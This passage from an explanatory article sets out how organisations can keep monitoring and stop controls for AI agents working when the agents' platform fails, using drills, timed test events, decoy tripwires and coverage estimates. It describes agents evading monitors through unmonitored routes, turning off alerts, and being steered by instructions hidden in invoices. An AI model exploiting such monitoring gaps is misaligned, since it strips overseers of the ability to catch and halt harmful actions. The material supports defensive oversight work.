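A chemical reactor needs a different default. Suppose an agent controls the flow of ingredients and cooling water for a reaction that gives off heat. Without enough cooling, the temperature rises by 2°C a minute and becomes dangerous after rising 20°C. If the agent stops with the cooling valve nearly closed, the operators have ten minutes to restore cooling. Cutting power to the whole unit could be worse, because the pumps and the stirrer would stop too. Letting the agent finish its current step is no safer if that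 step adds ingredients for another half hour.

The safer default is to hand the valves over to a conventional controller, separate from the agent's platform. This controller stops the flow of ingredients, opens the cooling water fully and keeps the stirrer running until the temperature falls. The agent may keep reading the instruments but can no longer change anything. The plant's safety system stays in place in case the handover fails.

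Holding the payment queue for a minute does almost no harm, so the payments company can act after 30 seconds of silence. A handover at the plant may ruin a batch, so the plant might alert an operator after 30 seconds and hand over after two minutes, provided the reactor can safely wait that long.

### Drills for each shared component

Working on paper, the company can find many of the components that its monitoring shares with the agent platform. Engineers start with the alert on the supervisor's phone and trace it back to the payment log, listing what each step needs: power, network, login service, web address, software image, update schedule and suppliers. They should include items that expire, because one forgotten certificate or unpaid bill could disable several steps on the same day. They then mark everything the agent platform also uses.

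The map will be incomplete because suppliers have their own suppliers. The next step is to disconnect each shared component at a quiet time, with payment releases on hold.

| Component to disconnect | What should still happen |
|---|---|
| Agent platform | A supervisor can hold the queue and revoke the agents' logins |
| Company login service | The emergency account opens the dashboard |
| Monitor | The watchdog raises an alert within 30 seconds, and the queue holds its payments |
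| Main paging supplier | The alert arrives by the other route |
| Main cloud provider | The copied logs, the watchdog and the emergency dashboard remain available |

The last drill is the most disruptive and probably the most informative. Switching off one program doesn't show what happens when its whole supplier goes offline, and OnlineOrNot's frequent tests missed dependencies that the real outage exposed.

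A drill also lets people practice workarounds before they need them. During the outage, Rozen changed a network setting to get back into his dashboard. The change exposed a bug, and the dashboard stayed down until 15:41. It would have returned at 14:33 without the change. Langfuse's engineers hadn't tested a route around Cloudflare and hesitated to use one. They published it for customers at 14:06, two and a half hours into the outage and 34 minutes before it ended.

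The exercise should continue until someone has handled the alert, because a drill that ends when the phone rings doesn't test the response. A participant in one of the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said it was unclear what the plan was when monitoring detected an anomaly.

### Harmless test events that time the whole chain

Drills test the path when something is broken, but the company also has to know how fast it works on an ordinary day. To measure this, an engineer could have a test agent queue a one-cent payment to an account that isn't in the supplier file but that the company owns, so the money stays with the company even if the payment goes through. The monitor should flag the payment, and the alert should reach a supervisor, who should hold it.

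Timing starts at the tool call and ends when the payment system confirms the hold. Each link records its own time, so the company can see which delay was longest. The machines' clocks have to agree, because an error of one minute could make a slow monitor look fast. Tests should come at random times, including nights and the last minutes before a release, and supervisors shouldn't be able to tell them from real alerts.

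A few successful tests prove little. If the chain fails once in 20 attempts, 20 tests have a 64% chance of revealing it:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A 95% chance requires 59 tests, which take two months at one a day or more than a year at one a week. The company can run most of them automatically up to the alert and include a person only in the rest, so that supervisors don't have to respond every day.

OpenAI is adding similar automated tests of its controls, and tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them. For example, the payments company could leave a fake database password among the agents' files. No task requires the password, so any attempt to use it deserves attention.

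### What 85% coverage means

A test event shows that the path works for one kind of traffic, but says nothing about traffic that never enters it. The share of harmful calls that the monitor catches depends on both coverage and detection:

share caught = coverage × detection rate

If the monitor checks 85% of calls and flags 90% of the harmful ones it checks, it catches 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%, of all harmful calls. Of the payments company's 105 harmful calls a year, it would catch about 80. It would miss about 16 because it didn't check them and about nine because it checked them but didn't flag them. Checking every call would raise the share caught to 90%, while a perfect detector with the same coverage would raise it only to 85%.

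The formula assumes that harmful calls are spread evenly. If calls outside the monitor's coverage were twice as likely to be harmful, the monitor would catch only about 67% of harmful calls. That difference is plausible, because unmonitored traffic often comes from unusual setups, and an agent trying to avoid the monitor would choose an unmonitored route.

With the seven-minute chain from the original example, the supervisor can stop only 53% of the harmful payments that the monitor catches in time, or about 41% of all harmful payments. If the company holds every payment in the queue until the supervisor has had time to respond, the share of all harmful payments that can be stopped returns to 76.5%.

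To measure coverage, the company has to count calls somewhere other than the monitor, because the monitor has no record of calls it never received. The company can compare the payment calls the monitor read with those in the payment system's log. For other calls, it can compare the agents' traces with network records and with the bill from the model's supplier. If the bill is for 200 million tokens and the traces account for only 170 million, the traces are probably missing 15% of the usage.

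Some agents may not appear in any of these records. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by a security vendor, in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems. Participants in the NIST workshops also worried about staff using AI services on personal accounts and devices. The coverage figure should therefore state which agents it includes.

METR estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI's system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as powerful, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The review covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, The Straits Times reports.

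### Cost, privacy and other objections

Cost is a reasonable objection to a separate monitoring path, which requires more money, computing and qualified staff. Rao and colleagues list all three among the barriers to monitoring. But some parts of the path cost little. If each of the company's 288,000 daily calls produces a two-kilobyte record, 90 days of logs take up about 52 gigabytes, which costs less than two dollars a month to store at typical cloud prices. A second set of computers for the monitor costs far more, mainly because someone has to maintain it.

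The benefit of those computers is uncertain. In the earlier example, the agent platform and the monitor shared two hours of faults a year. If each harmful call costs €18,400 and such calls are no more common during faults than at other times, a monitor that kept working during those hours would save at most about €440 a year. If they are a hundred times as common, it would save up to about €44,000. Holding the queue whenever the monitor stops reporting gives much of the same protection for far less money, as long as the work can wait.

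Copying records creates a privacy risk because they may contain personal data, such as a self-employed supplier's bank details. Removing names doesn't fully solve the problem, because timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help identify its user, according to one study cited in the NIST report. The company can copy only the fields its rules need and leave out the invoice text. It can also replace each account number with its own fixed code, so that the monitor can still detect a change. The deletion lock should last months, not years, because it is hard to reconcile with a person's right to have their data erased.

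The more data the company removes for privacy, the less information the outside monitor has about why an agent acted. It might see a payment to a new account but not the supplier's letter announcing the change. The company can reduce this problem by keeping the existing monitor, which reads the full trace. The outside monitor then needs only a few simple rules about amounts, accounts and changes to settings. It will raise some false alarms that the full trace would explain, but it can stop an unusual payment without the context of the whole task.

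A separate path also gives attackers more targets. The copied logs are valuable, and someone who stole the stop login could halt every payment. Limiting what each login can do reduces the damage. If the stop login can only hold payments, a thief could use it to delay them but not to release or redirect money. Fixed rules also help, because an attacker can hide instructions for a reviewing model in an invoice, but those instructions don't affect a rule that only compares account numbers.

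No monitoring path is completely independent. Both the agents and the monitor need electricity, the internet and people, and a small company may have one engineer who looks after everything. NERC removed the word "independent" from a draft of its alarm requirement for clarity. The watchdog it requires may run inside the monitoring system, provided the two don't fail together. The payments company can set itself a similar standard. For each failure on a written list, someone must still learn of it and be able to hold the payments. Unlike complete independence, this can be tested with a drill.

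### Where a small organisation should start

A company with one or two engineers can't build all of this at once. The order below starts with the separations that prevent permanent harm with little effort. No study has compared these measures, so the order is a judgement based on recent incidents and outages, and the effort estimates are rough.

| Priority | Separation | Main benefit | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
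| 1 | Different logins for agents and monitoring | An agent can't turn off alerts by mistake or on purpose | Hours |
| 2 | A hold in the payment system that also applies when the monitor is silent | Money stays in the company if another link fails | Days |
| 3 | A locked copy of the environment logs | Investigators can trust the records | Days |
| 4 | An outside watchdog and a second paging route | People learn quickly that monitoring has stopped | Hours, plus a monthly fee |
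| 5 | An emergency login and address for the dashboard | Supervisors can see and act during an outage | A day |
| 6 | Separate computing and updates for the monitor | Detection continues during an outage | Weeks, then regular maintenance |

Separate logins come first because they help every day, not only during outages. Separate computing comes last because the payments company can wait while its monitor is down. For work that can't wait, such as controlling a reactor or blocking an intruder, separate computing belongs near the top of the list.

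An organisation that can't maintain even the first few measures can reconsider whether it needs an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping those of little value. A conventional program that matches invoices with orders can't decide to turn off the alerts, although it won't be able to handle every letter from a supplier.
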